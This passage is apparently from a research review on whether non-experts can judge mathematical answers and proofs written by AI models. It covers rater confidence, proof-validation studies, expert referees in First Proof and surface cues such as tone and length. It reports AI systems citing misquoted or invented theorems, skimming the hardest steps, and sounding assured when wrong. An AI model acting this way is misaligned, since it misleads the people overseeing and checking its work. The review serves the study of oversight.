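In one of these experiments, 84 students took a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning brought back the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top. Each received five tests completed by other students and had to say how many questions each test-taker had answered correctly.

The top students' grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. Total grading errors over five tests averaged 9.2 questions for the top students and 17.4 for the bottom students, or about 1.8 and 3.5 per test. Regression in self-estimates cannot explain this difference, because the students were grading other people's work and the original grammar scores served only to select the graders.

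The students' opinions of their general ability would have been almost useless for choosing graders. Before the grading, the bottom students rated their grammar ability at the 67th percentile on average, and the top students rated theirs at the 72nd. Their estimates of their own test scores were more informative. The bottom students estimated 12.9 out of 20 on average, and the top students 16.9. Like Pajares and Miller's result, this suggests that it is better to ask raters about the specific task than about their general ability.

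The experiment doesn't give t or f for either group because the graders reported only a total for each test. A wrong answer they accepted could cancel out a correct one they rejected. Grading a grammar question is also almost the same task as answering it, which may not be true of a mathematical proof.

In the Wason experiment, Kruger and Dunning also changed people's ability. After the puzzles, they gave a randomly chosen half of the students a short training packet on testing logical rules, while the other half did an unrelated task for about the same time. All the students then marked each of their own answers as correct or incorrect. Among students from the bottom quarter, those with training judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly on average, and those without it judged 3.5 correctly.

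We can estimate f from these figures. The untrained students misjudged 6.5 of their ten answers. Students in the bottom quarter had solved only 0.3 puzzles on average, so nearly all of these misjudgements must have been wrong answers they accepted, and so their f was roughly two thirds. For the trained students, f was at most about 7%.

This is good evidence that learning to solve a problem can make someone much better at checking answers to it, at least when one short lesson covers the whole method. The two-thirds figure probably overstates how often the untrained students would have accepted other people's mistakes, because they had chosen these answers themselves a few minutes earlier and had presumably found them convincing.

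### Learners judging chatbot answers

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) studied a situation closer to CheckMate's in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* They gave physics students at the University of Göttingen three mechanics questions. Before seeing any answers, and without solving the questions, the students estimated how many points out of 6 they would get for each one in an exam. They then rated four answers per question, all labelled as ChatGPT's. Three came from ChatGPT, and each was wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading. The researchers wrote the fourth, which was correct.

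For each of the 97 students in the analysis, Dahlkemper and colleagues subtracted the average accuracy rating of the three ChatGPT answers from the rating of the correct solution. On an easy question about cylinders rolling down a slope, this difference was larger for students with higher self-estimates, and self-estimates accounted for about 14% of the variation. On a question about waves, they accounted for 11%, a result at the edge of statistical significance.

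The relationship disappeared on the hardest question, which asked why scraps of paper gather in the middle of a glass of water after someone stirs it. Friction with the bottom of the glass creates an inward flow there, which carries the scraps to the middle. One ChatGPT answer attributed the effect to buoyancy and a "natural balancing of the currents", which does not explain why the scraps end up in the middle. The students rated it almost as accurate as the correct solution. The difference was small but statistically significant in the detailed analysis, although the abstract describes the two ratings as equal. The question was new to most students and few of them had reason to feel confident, so there may have been too few confident students to show a relationship.

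In signal detection terms, the gap measures discrimination. It suggests that less confident students were worse at telling good answers from bad ones, at least on the two easier questions. It does not measure their willingness to accept answers, because a student who gives every answer a middling mark has a gap of zero without approving any. Dahlkemper and colleagues did not test the students' ability. Most students had seen the cylinder question and its solution in class a few weeks earlier, so the confident ones may have been comparing the answers with a solution they remembered.

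Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, measured knowledge with a test instead. They randomly assigned 252 learners to receive either no feedback on twelve mathematics problems or language-model feedback that was wrong in none, half or all of the cases. Learners who scored higher on the initial test were better at recognising wrong feedback. This supports the link between ability and checking in mathematics itself, but the researchers did not examine whether learners' confidence also predicted how well they recognised wrong feedback.

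In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a statistics tutor that made planned factual errors. Their 177 participants could consult a textbook and the internet, and could earn a small bonus by pressing a button to report a faulty response. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose tutor made no errors.

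Participants' explanations support the premise that people accept what they cannot check. Some checked a response only if it conflicted with what they already knew, so those who knew little rarely saw a reason to check. Others were new to the topic and assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. But not reporting an error is weaker evidence of acceptance than calling an answer correct, because some learners may have had doubts and moved on. The groups less likely to report errors were people with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers. Stevens News mentions less prior knowledge only in connection with a larger drop in practice scores.

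Engineering students showed the opposite tendency when they had to give a verdict. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), 38 students judged four answers by GPT-5.1 to multiple-choice questions on mechanics and electromagnetism. Two of the answers were wrong. The students accepted wrong answers in 6 of 76 cases (7.9%) and rejected correct ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%). The pooled verdicts give a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about 0.3, which means the students distinguished correct from wrong answers well and were fairly strict about accepting an answer.

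The setting probably explains much of the contrast with Li and colleagues' learners. The engineering students had taken or were taking relevant courses, and the questions covered basic concepts. The survey had already asked how confident they were at detecting AI hallucinations, so they had reason to expect some. Li and colleagues' participants were busy learning statistics and had to decide when to stop and check. The same person might be stricter in a survey than when using a chatbot for homework.

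In Deutsch and Oca's study, students who felt more confident about detecting hallucinations gave slightly fewer correct verdicts, with a correlation of −0.30 that fell just short of statistical significance. Students' confidence in their verdicts was mostly high whether the verdicts were right or wrong. These results are tentative because there were only four answers per student. Confidence in spotting a chatbot's errors is also different from confidence in solving the problem.

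### Confidence and deference to a machine

Raters' confidence may affect their threshold for accepting an answer as well as reflect their ability. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their own performance on a decision task relied less on advice from an AI system, and did worse as a result. This suggests that weak raters don't always accept the answers they are shown. A weak rater who overestimates their ability may reject a correct answer because it differs from their own.

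*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested the effect of helping people match their confidence to their accuracy. Participants who received this help agreed with the AI's suggestions about as often as a comparison group did, but when they and the AI disagreed, they more often sided with whichever was more confident. An unsure rater who follows this rule will tend to accept a proof that a chatbot presents with complete confidence, whether or not the proof is correct.

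If that is how unsure raters decide, making the chatbot sound less certain should make them stricter. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that learners adopted fewer wrong responses from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Because the warnings came with every response, they could not help learners identify the wrong ones. The most likely explanation is that learners raised their threshold for accepting a response, in which case they would also have adopted fewer correct ones.

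### An experiment that would measure the effect

None of these studies combines a confidence rating for each problem, a separate test of ability, and mathematics known to be wrong. An experiment with all three could use expert-confirmed mistakes by current models and pair each wrong answer with a correct one of similar length and style. Each rater would see only one answer to any given problem, chosen at random, so that confident and unsure raters judged equally deceptive material.

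Raters would state their confidence after reading the problem and before seeing the answer. The order matters because *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence an AI system expresses. A rater who reads a fluent proof first may decide they could have written it.

Researchers could test raters' ability by writing a second problem for each original that requires the same method, and having raters solve it on another day. Having them solve the original before rating the answer would change how they read the answer, and having them solve it afterwards would mostly test what they remembered of the answer.

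Half of the raters, chosen at random, would have the option "I can't tell". The others would have to call each answer correct or incorrect. The forced verdicts would give d′ and c at each level of confidence, and the optional abstentions would show what unsure raters do when they don't have to choose. The researchers should count abstentions in the denominator of f. If raters accept 20 of 100 wrong answers, reject 30 and abstain on 50, f is 20%. Leaving out the abstentions would double it to 40%.

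Recording how long raters spend on each answer would help to separate the rival explanations:

| If unsure raters... | Compared with confident raters, they should show |
|---|---|
| cannot check as well | lower d′ |
| defer to the model | lower c, and few abstentions when they have the option |
| distrust what they cannot follow | higher c, or many abstentions |
| check harder | more time per answer, and higher d′ than others of equal ability |

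The analysis would compare raters with different confidence but similar scores on the sibling problems. If confidence predicted nothing beyond what ability does, it would be useful only as an easier substitute for a test. If low confidence still predicted a lower c, unsure raters would be more inclined to accept wrong answers than their ability alone would suggest.

The experiment would have to be much larger than CheckMate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false acceptance rates of 20% and 10% at the usual significance level, it would need about 200 ratings of wrong answers in each confidence group, and more if several ratings come from the same person or concern the same problem.

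## Whether someone who cannot solve a problem can check an answer to it

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. The solver has to search for a method among many that lead nowhere, while the checker only has to decide whether the method on the page works. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes trial and error, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 gives that number. In cases like this, it hardly matters whether raters could solve the problem themselves. How far this extends to other problems depends on what the checker has to know.

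### Three checks and the knowledge they need

The equation x³ = 15x + 4 is hard to solve without training. The standard formula for cubic equations gives the answer as a sum of two cube roots, each containing the square root of −121. A rater who has never seen the formula can still check the answer x = 4 by replacing x with 4, which gives 64 on both sides.

If the question asked for all the real solutions, however, "x = 4" would be wrong, because −2 + √3 and −2 − √3 also satisfy the equation. Substituting 4 would not reveal that these solutions are missing. To find that out, the rater would have to know that a cubic equation can have three real solutions, or sketch a graph, and either requires some of the knowledge needed to solve the problem.

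Following an elementary proof takes more than arithmetic. Consider this purported proof that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime number p:

1. Let n be an odd number that is not divisible by 3.
2. n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1).
3. n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is divisible by 4 and their product is divisible by 8.
4. One of the consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1 is divisible by 3. It is not n, so (n − 1)(n + 1) is divisible by 3.
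5. Since n² − 1 is divisible by both 8 and 3, it is divisible by 24.
6. A prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself, so the result holds for every prime.

A reader who would never have thought of the factorisation can still confirm lines 2 to 5 with school algebra. The mistake is in line 6. The primes 2 and 3 do not meet the condition in line 1, and the claim is false for both, since 2² − 1 = 3 and 3² − 1 = 8. The first half of line 6 is true, so a reader can easily miss the mistake in the second half. Finding it requires no further mathematics, but the reader has to go back to line 1 and try the smallest primes.

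A proof that leaves out a case may contain no false line. The rater has to work out independently which cases exist and then check whether the proof covers them. The rater also has to read the problem closely, because some omissions are harmless. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs with a longer published one and marked three wrong for leaving out a case. Two experts found that the problem statement did not ask for that case, so the proofs were correct.

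A proof that cites specialist theorems is harder still to check. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its tests of AI systems on unpublished research problems. One problem was to prove or disprove that a certain random process has at most one invariant distribution, meaning a probability distribution over its states that the process leaves unchanged. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an argument presented as a complete proof. The argument relied on a published theorem that holds for *almost every* state, meaning that any exceptions have total probability zero, but it quoted the theorem as holding for every state.

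This small change of wording removes the difficulty. The proof had to exclude the possibility of a second invariant distribution concentrated entirely on the exceptional states. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors comment that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate". A rater who checked only whether each line followed from the previous ones would probably find nothing wrong, because the error is in the quoted theorem.

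A non-expert has a better chance of catching some other bad citations. On a geometry problem, the same model quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a particular proposition in an earlier paper by the problem's author. A patient reader could open that paper and find that it contains no such statement. On a probability problem, the model based its proof on a lemma that its sources do not contain. The referees also noticed that a slightly weaker version of the lemma would imply a form of an open conjecture. A specialist would suspect the lemma at once, but someone who had never heard of the conjecture would have no reason to.

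| Check | Knowledge needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting a root into an equation | Arithmetic | Other roots |
| Following an elementary proof line by line | School algebra, and attention to conditions | A missing case, or a case that does not meet a condition |
| Judging a proof that cites specialist theorems | What the theorems say, and which claims in the field are still open | A misquoted, invented or unproved theorem |

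### Annotators without expertise on simple tasks

People without special training can be very consistent at finding mistakes when everything they need is on the page. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 300 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 model to each of four kinds of task: sorting words alphabetically, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction and multi-step arithmetic. The average solution length for each task was between 5 and 12 steps. Annotators with no expertise in the subject received written guidelines, then went through each solution in order and stopped at the first wrong step.

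In one solution to a problem that involved sorting four words, PaLM 2 left out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step. A reader can spot the omission by comparing that step with the original list. At least three people annotated each solution, and Tyen and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and can handle more than two raters. Alpha ranged from 0.979 for word sorting to 0.998 for tracking shuffled objects (1 is perfect agreement).

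The researchers chose tasks on which mistakes were likely to be unambiguous and could be found without expert knowledge. The annotators could almost certainly have solved these tasks given enough time, so they were not non-experts in the sense used here. The result therefore does not show whether people can check answers to problems they could not solve.

Annotators who agreed may also have missed some of the same mistakes. In multi-step arithmetic, 255 of the 300 final answers were marked wrong, but the majority of annotators found a mistake in only 238 solutions. At least 17 solutions therefore had a final answer marked wrong but no step that the majority considered a mistake. A program had checked whether the final answers exactly matched stored ones, so some of the 17 may have been correct answers in an unexpected format. The other obvious explanation is that annotators overlooked the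 same mistakes.

Reliable labels are harder to get for harder material. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) object in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* that word sorting is unlike the practical uses of language models, and they built a more realistic collection of mistakes. But they also avoided tasks that need expert knowledge, because human annotators would find them too difficult. Their mathematical task needs only high-school mathematics, and their annotators were 14 faculty members and graduate students. Agreement in collections like these is high partly because they leave out the problems on which a rater's lack of expertise would matter most.

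### How students and mathematicians read proofs

Proof validation means reading a purported proof to decide whether it proves its claim. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Selden and Selden interviewed eight undergraduates at the start of a course on writing proofs. The students judged four arguments, all written by other students, for the claim that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Only one was a proof. Another proved the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n². A student who checked only its algebra would find little wrong with it.

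At first, 46% of the students' judgements were correct, rising to 81% by the end of the interview, although nobody had taught them how to judge arguments. Selden and Selden credit the improvement to the rereading and reflection that the interview encouraged. These percentages need careful interpretation, because a student who rejected all four arguments without reading them would have scored 75%.

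About 17 of the students' 32 initial judgements were not correct. At most eight of those could concern the valid proof, so the students failed to reject a wrong argument in at least nine of the 24 judgements they made about wrong arguments.

Alcock and Weber (2005), in *Proof Validation in Real Analysis*, gave 13 undergraduates a short argument that √n tends to infinity as n does. The argument correctly showed that √n always increases with n, and concluded that it must tend to infinity. Both statements are true, but the second does not follow from the first, because a sequence can increase forever and still stay below a fixed number, as 1 − 1/n stays below 1.

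Six of the 13 students rejected the argument, but only two because of the missing link. Most of the students could see the problem once the interviewer drew their attention to that step. They had the knowledge to check the argument but had not used it. The same prompt would not help someone who lacked that knowledge, so a low rate of error detection can come from either a lack of knowledge or a failure to use it.

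Eye movements give some idea of how experienced readers look for these links. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock tracked the eyes of 18 beginning undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians as they judged short purported proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulae. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as searching for the unstated reason one line follows from another. Eye-tracking cannot confirm what a reader is thinking, but this interpretation fits the mistake that Alcock and Weber's students missed.

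These experiments are small, and the researchers did not compare each student's ability to prove a theorem with their ability to judge proofs of it. The experiments give some evidence about how much solving ability helps, but stronger evidence that following each line of a proof is not enough to judge it.

### How often experts agree

Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians also sometimes disagreed about whether a short argument was valid. With Mejia-Ramos and Weber, they tested this on a larger scale in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013). They asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a purported proof that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c. The argument starts from a rule that every calculus student learns, which holds when k is not −1:

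∫ xᵏ dx = xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) + constant.

With a suitable choice of constant, the right-hand side becomes (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) plus a new constant. As k approaches −1, this fraction approaches ln x, which leads to the conclusion that ln x is an integral of 1/x. The conclusion is true, but the argument does not justify treating the limit of the integrals as the integral of the limit, and the two are not always equal.

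About 27% of the mathematicians judged the argument valid and the rest judged it invalid. At those rates, two randomly chosen mathematicians would give the same verdict about 61% of the time. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the material is undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and most of those who accepted it still did after reading another mathematician's objection. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

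One argument, apparently chosen because it was debatable, cannot give a general rate of disagreement. Experts agree more often when they have a marking scheme. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 answers by high-school students to exam questions on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives. A second evaluator re-marked 50 of these with the same marking scheme, without seeing the first marks. The two evaluators gave the same mark to 41 of the 50 answers (82%) and differed by one point on the other nine. Agreement may well be lower on unfamiliar proofs marked without a scheme, because these answers came from students rather than language models and the scheme had already settled what each step was worth.

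Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*. Two specialists independently judged 180 answers by language models to university textbook problems, most of which asked for a proof. Both had a reference solution, but neither knew which model had written an answer or how an automatic judge had assessed it. The specialists agreed on 89.4% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.77. The sample overrepresented answers on which repeated automatic reviews had disagreed, so agreement on an ordinary batch might be higher.

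When both specialists rejected an answer, they also had to name the first step with a substantive error. They named the same step in only 52.8% of these cases, and came within one step of each other in 76.9%. One plausible reason for the disagreement is that one expert objects as soon as a step lacks support, while the other waits for a false statement.

These figures are a sensible standard for judging other raters. A non-expert who matched one specialist's labels 85% of the time on material like Fang and colleagues' would do only slightly worse than a second specialist, and not every mismatch would be the non-expert's mistake.

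### Research-level proofs in First Proof

Even finding someone who can check an answer to a research problem is difficult. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research in February and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could post solutions, and mathematicians discussed them online, but the organisers did not formally grade this batch.

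OpenAI at first thought its model's solution to the second problem was probably correct. After First Proof published its commentary and other mathematicians examined the argument, the company said it now believed the solution was wrong.

*RMA* (2026) evaluated first-batch solutions more systematically, using at least three experts per problem who did not know which system had written each solution. A solution counted as correct only if all the experts accepted it and as incorrect only if all rejected it; otherwise, it was inconclusive. This rule makes it less likely that a wrong proof will count as correct, but a single strict expert can also keep a correct proof from counting as correct.

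The organisers graded the second batch themselves in June 2026. They tested four AI systems on ten new problems and received 39 solutions. The problems' authors suggested referees from their own fields, and about 30 of these specialists met at Harvard to read the solutions. Most were judging solutions to someone else's problem, unlike a grader who has already solved the question. Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had produced it. They sorted solutions into four categories: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject.

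Referees classed a revision as minor rather than major if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the error and saw no need to check the correction afterwards. The editors' final decisions put 5 solutions in the first category, 12 in the second, 3 in the third and 19 in the last. Only solutions in the top two categories passed, so 22 of the 39 failed. To distinguish minor from major revisions, a referee has to spot the error and also predict how difficult it will be to repair.

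One solution to a problem about matroids, which are structures that generalise linear independence, shows how hard checking an answer can be. The solution relied on a "fact" for which it cited two sources. One proves the fact only in a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a lot of time looking for a proof, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. Someone outside the field might have found the proof of the special case and taken it as confirmation.

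The referees also noticed that AI solutions often treated the routine parts of an argument in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. A rater with partial knowledge can usually check little beyond the routine parts. Confirming them may increase the rater's confidence without providing much evidence that the hardest steps are correct.

The way a solution is written can make it hard to check, even for specialists. Three referees judged a solution to a problem about lattices correct and complete, but one warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". A referee of an operator algebra solution wrote that only a limited number of experts could understand it as it stood, and estimated that such an expert would need two days to a week to fix it.

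The referees were far from unanimous. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the second batch to build a test for automatic graders. It left out one system, whose proofs contained many errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. Fewer than 20 of about 30 solutions remained. Some disagreements were minor. On one computability problem, one referee thought the solution essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, both of which are passing grades.

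Experts may also postpone a firm verdict. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a solution by one of the four systems to an open problem that a member of the system's development team had submitted. The developers sent the solution to three outside specialists, who judged the argument "likely correct". The team member and the specialists have since substantially verified the proof while preparing a follow-up paper. A rating form that offered only "correct" and "incorrect" would not have shown the difference between these two stages.

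The third batch, released on 14 October 2026, discouraged systems from submitting wrong proofs. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank page or an openly partial result received zero for correctness. The scoring thus accounts for the time experts lose on a wrong proof.

### From general graders to specialists on Erdős problems

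Google DeepMind faced the same shortage of experts when it tried its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems from a website devoted to the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site listed all of them as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how they reduced the work in stages:

| Stage | Who or what judged | Solutions remaining |
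|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter | Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| First human grading | Mathematicians, mostly from other fields | 27 |
| Specialist review | Experts in the relevant field, with outside help where needed | 13 |

Twelve of the 212 solutions were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed, although the automatic verifier had passed them as potentially correct. The remaining 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

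The mathematicians in the middle stage are a good example of non-expert raters with strong general training. Feng and colleagues asked them to work quickly and accepted that this might make their judgements noisier. They seem to have judged the logic fairly well. Only 27 solutions went on to the specialists, but the final count includes 63 technically correct ones, so the general graders probably recognised at least 36 correct arguments that they did not pass on. They may have seen that these proofs answered a trivial version of the question.

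It is harder to say how many correct solutions the screening stage rejected. Estimating the true acceptance rate would require specialists to reread a sample of the rejected solutions, and Feng and colleagues do not report that they did. A screening stage like this can reject many correct solutions even when nearly all the solutions it passes are correct.

The last stage took the longest. Most of the difficulty was in finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem, rather than in checking proofs. Aletheia had often given a technical term a valid meaning that differed from the one used on the website. This investigation substantially reduced the count of meaningfully correct solutions, and the number of apparently new solutions found by Aletheia alone fell from nine to five. Feng and colleagues attribute these reductions to questions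 about the literature rather than to mathematical errors.

They even suggest that non-mathematicians or formal proof checkers may sometimes be able to establish correctness, while only expert mathematicians can accurately judge significance. That seems reasonable for short solutions to obscure problems, many of which were simple once found. It is less convincing for the First Proof problems, where specialists had to read closely to find a single misquoted theorem.

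In one case, even comparing the solution with the problem's source would not have shown that it answered the wrong problem. Aletheia correctly solved the nontrivial problem listed as number 75 as written, and the website had copied the statement accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then explained that Erdős's wording was flawed and that he had intended a different problem. A careful rater without their knowledge would have accepted the proof.

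## Why wrong mathematics can look right

A rater who cannot check an argument can still judge it by its length, how tidy it is, how confident it sounds, and whether it comes from a source they trust, such as a famous mathematician or a chatbot that was right before. None of these features proves that the argument is right or wrong, but it is reasonable to judge by them. For example, a teacher who sees a page of crossed-out algebra expects to find mistakes in it, and usually does.

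### When a surface cue is worth using

Suppose a rater ignores the mathematics, accepts every answer written in an assured tone and rejects the rest. The true acceptance rate, t, is then the share of correct answers that sound assured, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that do. If students sound assured in 80% of their correct answers and 40% of their wrong ones, then t is 80% and f is 40%, and the rater does much better than guessing.

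People learn what good mathematics looks like from teachers, textbooks and classmates, whose confusion tends to show in their writing. A language model can write smoothly about mathematics that it gets wrong, so a rater's habit of trusting answers that sound assured can work for human authors but fail for a model. For example, if a model sounded assured in 98% of its correct answers and 96% of its wrong ones (invented figures), the rater would accept nearly all of them.

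### Ease of reading and familiar layout

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information, and psychologists have found that people often treat it as a sign of truth. In *The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment*, Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008) tested a version of this idea in arithmetic. Participants had to decide quickly whether sums were correct, with the numbers shown as patterns of dots. In two experiments, they accepted sums with symmetrical patterns more often than sums with asymmetrical ones.

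Symmetric dot patterns raised the acceptance rates for both correct sums (t) and wrong sums (f), as happens when a rater lowers the threshold for accepting an answer. If symmetry had only made the dots easier to count, t should have risen and f should have fallen. The experiments tested only very simple arithmetic under time pressure, so the effect may not extend to judging proofs.

Symmetry was unrelated to correctness in these sums, so it was useless as a cue. Ease of reading is more informative in ordinary mathematical writing, because people who understand a proof can usually explain it clearly, and readers are more likely to notice a mistake in a clear text. But ease of reading is misleading when a text is easy to read because it skips the difficult part. The First Proof referees saw something close to this in AI solutions that treated routine steps at length and covered the hardest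 ones too briefly.

Layout can also interfere with checking. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, asked participants to judge whether algebraic equations were valid, which required applying the order of operations. In each of four experiments, the visual grouping of the symbols either supported the correct order or worked against it. Spacing can work against it, as in 2+3 × 4+5, where the gaps suggest adding first, which gives 45, but the rule is to multiply first, which gives 19. Participants were most accurate when the grouping agreed with the rule, even though the layout has no mathematical meaning.

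Even professional mathematicians respond to presentation. In *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos showed research mathematicians and successful undergraduates arguments that relied on a picture. Both groups found an argument significantly more persuasive when text described the picture. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that mathematicians worry less about relying on an image when it is described in words.

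Definitions, cases and numbered steps are a reasonable guide to whether a proof is correct when the author had to work out each step's claim to write it down. But a language model can produce the headings without doing the work, as Llama did in its solution to the counting problem about pairs of subsets. A reader who skims the headings would see a complete plan and might assume that the model had followed it.

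### Length and an assured tone

A short answer to a hard problem often leaves something out, so length can be a sign that the writer has dealt with the details, but it can also be padding. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested the effect of length on people who mostly could not have answered the questions themselves. The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some questions were trivia, and others were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers high-school to professional subjects and on which people without the relevant expertise score close to chance.

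Because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its multiple-choice questions right, and Google's PaLM 2 got 50%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made participants more confident in an answer even when the answers were no more accurate.

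A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which readers do not normally see. Steyvers and colleagues made expressed certainty a more informative cue by matching the wording of the model's explanations to this internal confidence. Participants' estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. By contrast, Li and colleagues programmed their statistics chatbot to sound uncertain every time, which could only make users more cautious in general. Steyvers and colleagues did not ask participants to judge proofs, where a model's confidence in its final answer might be a poor guide to whether a particular step is valid.

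In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how an assured tone affects error detection. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked each output for several kinds of error, including factual errors, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues annotated a sample themselves to estimate the actual number of errors.

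The table leaves out outputs in which the model refused to answer. The last column is my most favourable estimate of f, which assumes every error the crowdworkers marked was real.

| Tone | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with a factual error, according to Hosking and colleagues | Implied f, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
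| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The authoritative outputs contained the most errors, and the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The estimates are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 outputs for each tone, and they acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. Besides differing in tone, the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, which would have made them easier to check.

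Another of their tests suggests that a general impression can influence a specific verdict. Some crowdworkers saw a response that the model had written for a different request. Such responses deserved a low mark for relevance, but the crowdworkers also marked them down for factual accuracy, even though the mismatch had no bearing on whether their statements were true. If raters of mathematics do the same, they will give a well-organised and helpful-looking answer some credit for correctness before checking a step. This could also explain part of the high correlation between helpfulness and correctness in CheckMate.

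Hosking and colleagues used no mathematical material. Tone is a useful guide when writers sound unsure about the steps they doubt, as honest students and colleagues usually do. A rater cannot rely on tone when a model uses the same tone throughout.

### The presence of equations

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether a meaningless equation impresses readers. He suspected that some researchers in interdisciplinary social science used mathematics mainly to make their papers look impressive. He recruited 200 American adults who had a postgraduate degree and experience reading research reports. Each participant read two abstracts from published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

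Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, with an equation and the claim that a mathematical model had been developed "to describe sequential effects". He adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
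|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

The advantage was statistically significant for the humanities and social science group, the "other" group and the sample as a whole. It was at least as large among the most experienced readers of research, who had read over 100 reports, as among those who had read 10 to 100.

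Eriksson thinks that people without mathematical training find it hard to evaluate the equation and are impressed by what they do not understand, but he notes that he did not test this explanation and that the groups may differ in ways other than training. The equation may also have had a small effect on the mathematics and science group. Given the spread of their ratings, the true average effect could plausibly lie between about −6 and +3 points.

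Eriksson's experiment measured judged research quality, so it is only indirect evidence about ratings of mathematical correctness. The presence of equations rarely helps raters tell correct mathematical answers from wrong ones, because both are full of them. A more relevant test would be to add an unnecessary but advanced-looking step to a wrong proof and see whether more raters accepted it. Eriksson's result gives some reason to expect that they would, at least among raters who could not follow the step.

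### Trust in the source

Mathematicians often say that a proof should be judged by its content, whoever wrote it. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested whether mathematicians do this. In the first of three experiments, 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates read three arguments and rated how persuasive they found each one, from 0% to 100%. For each argument, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos randomly chose whether to name the author.

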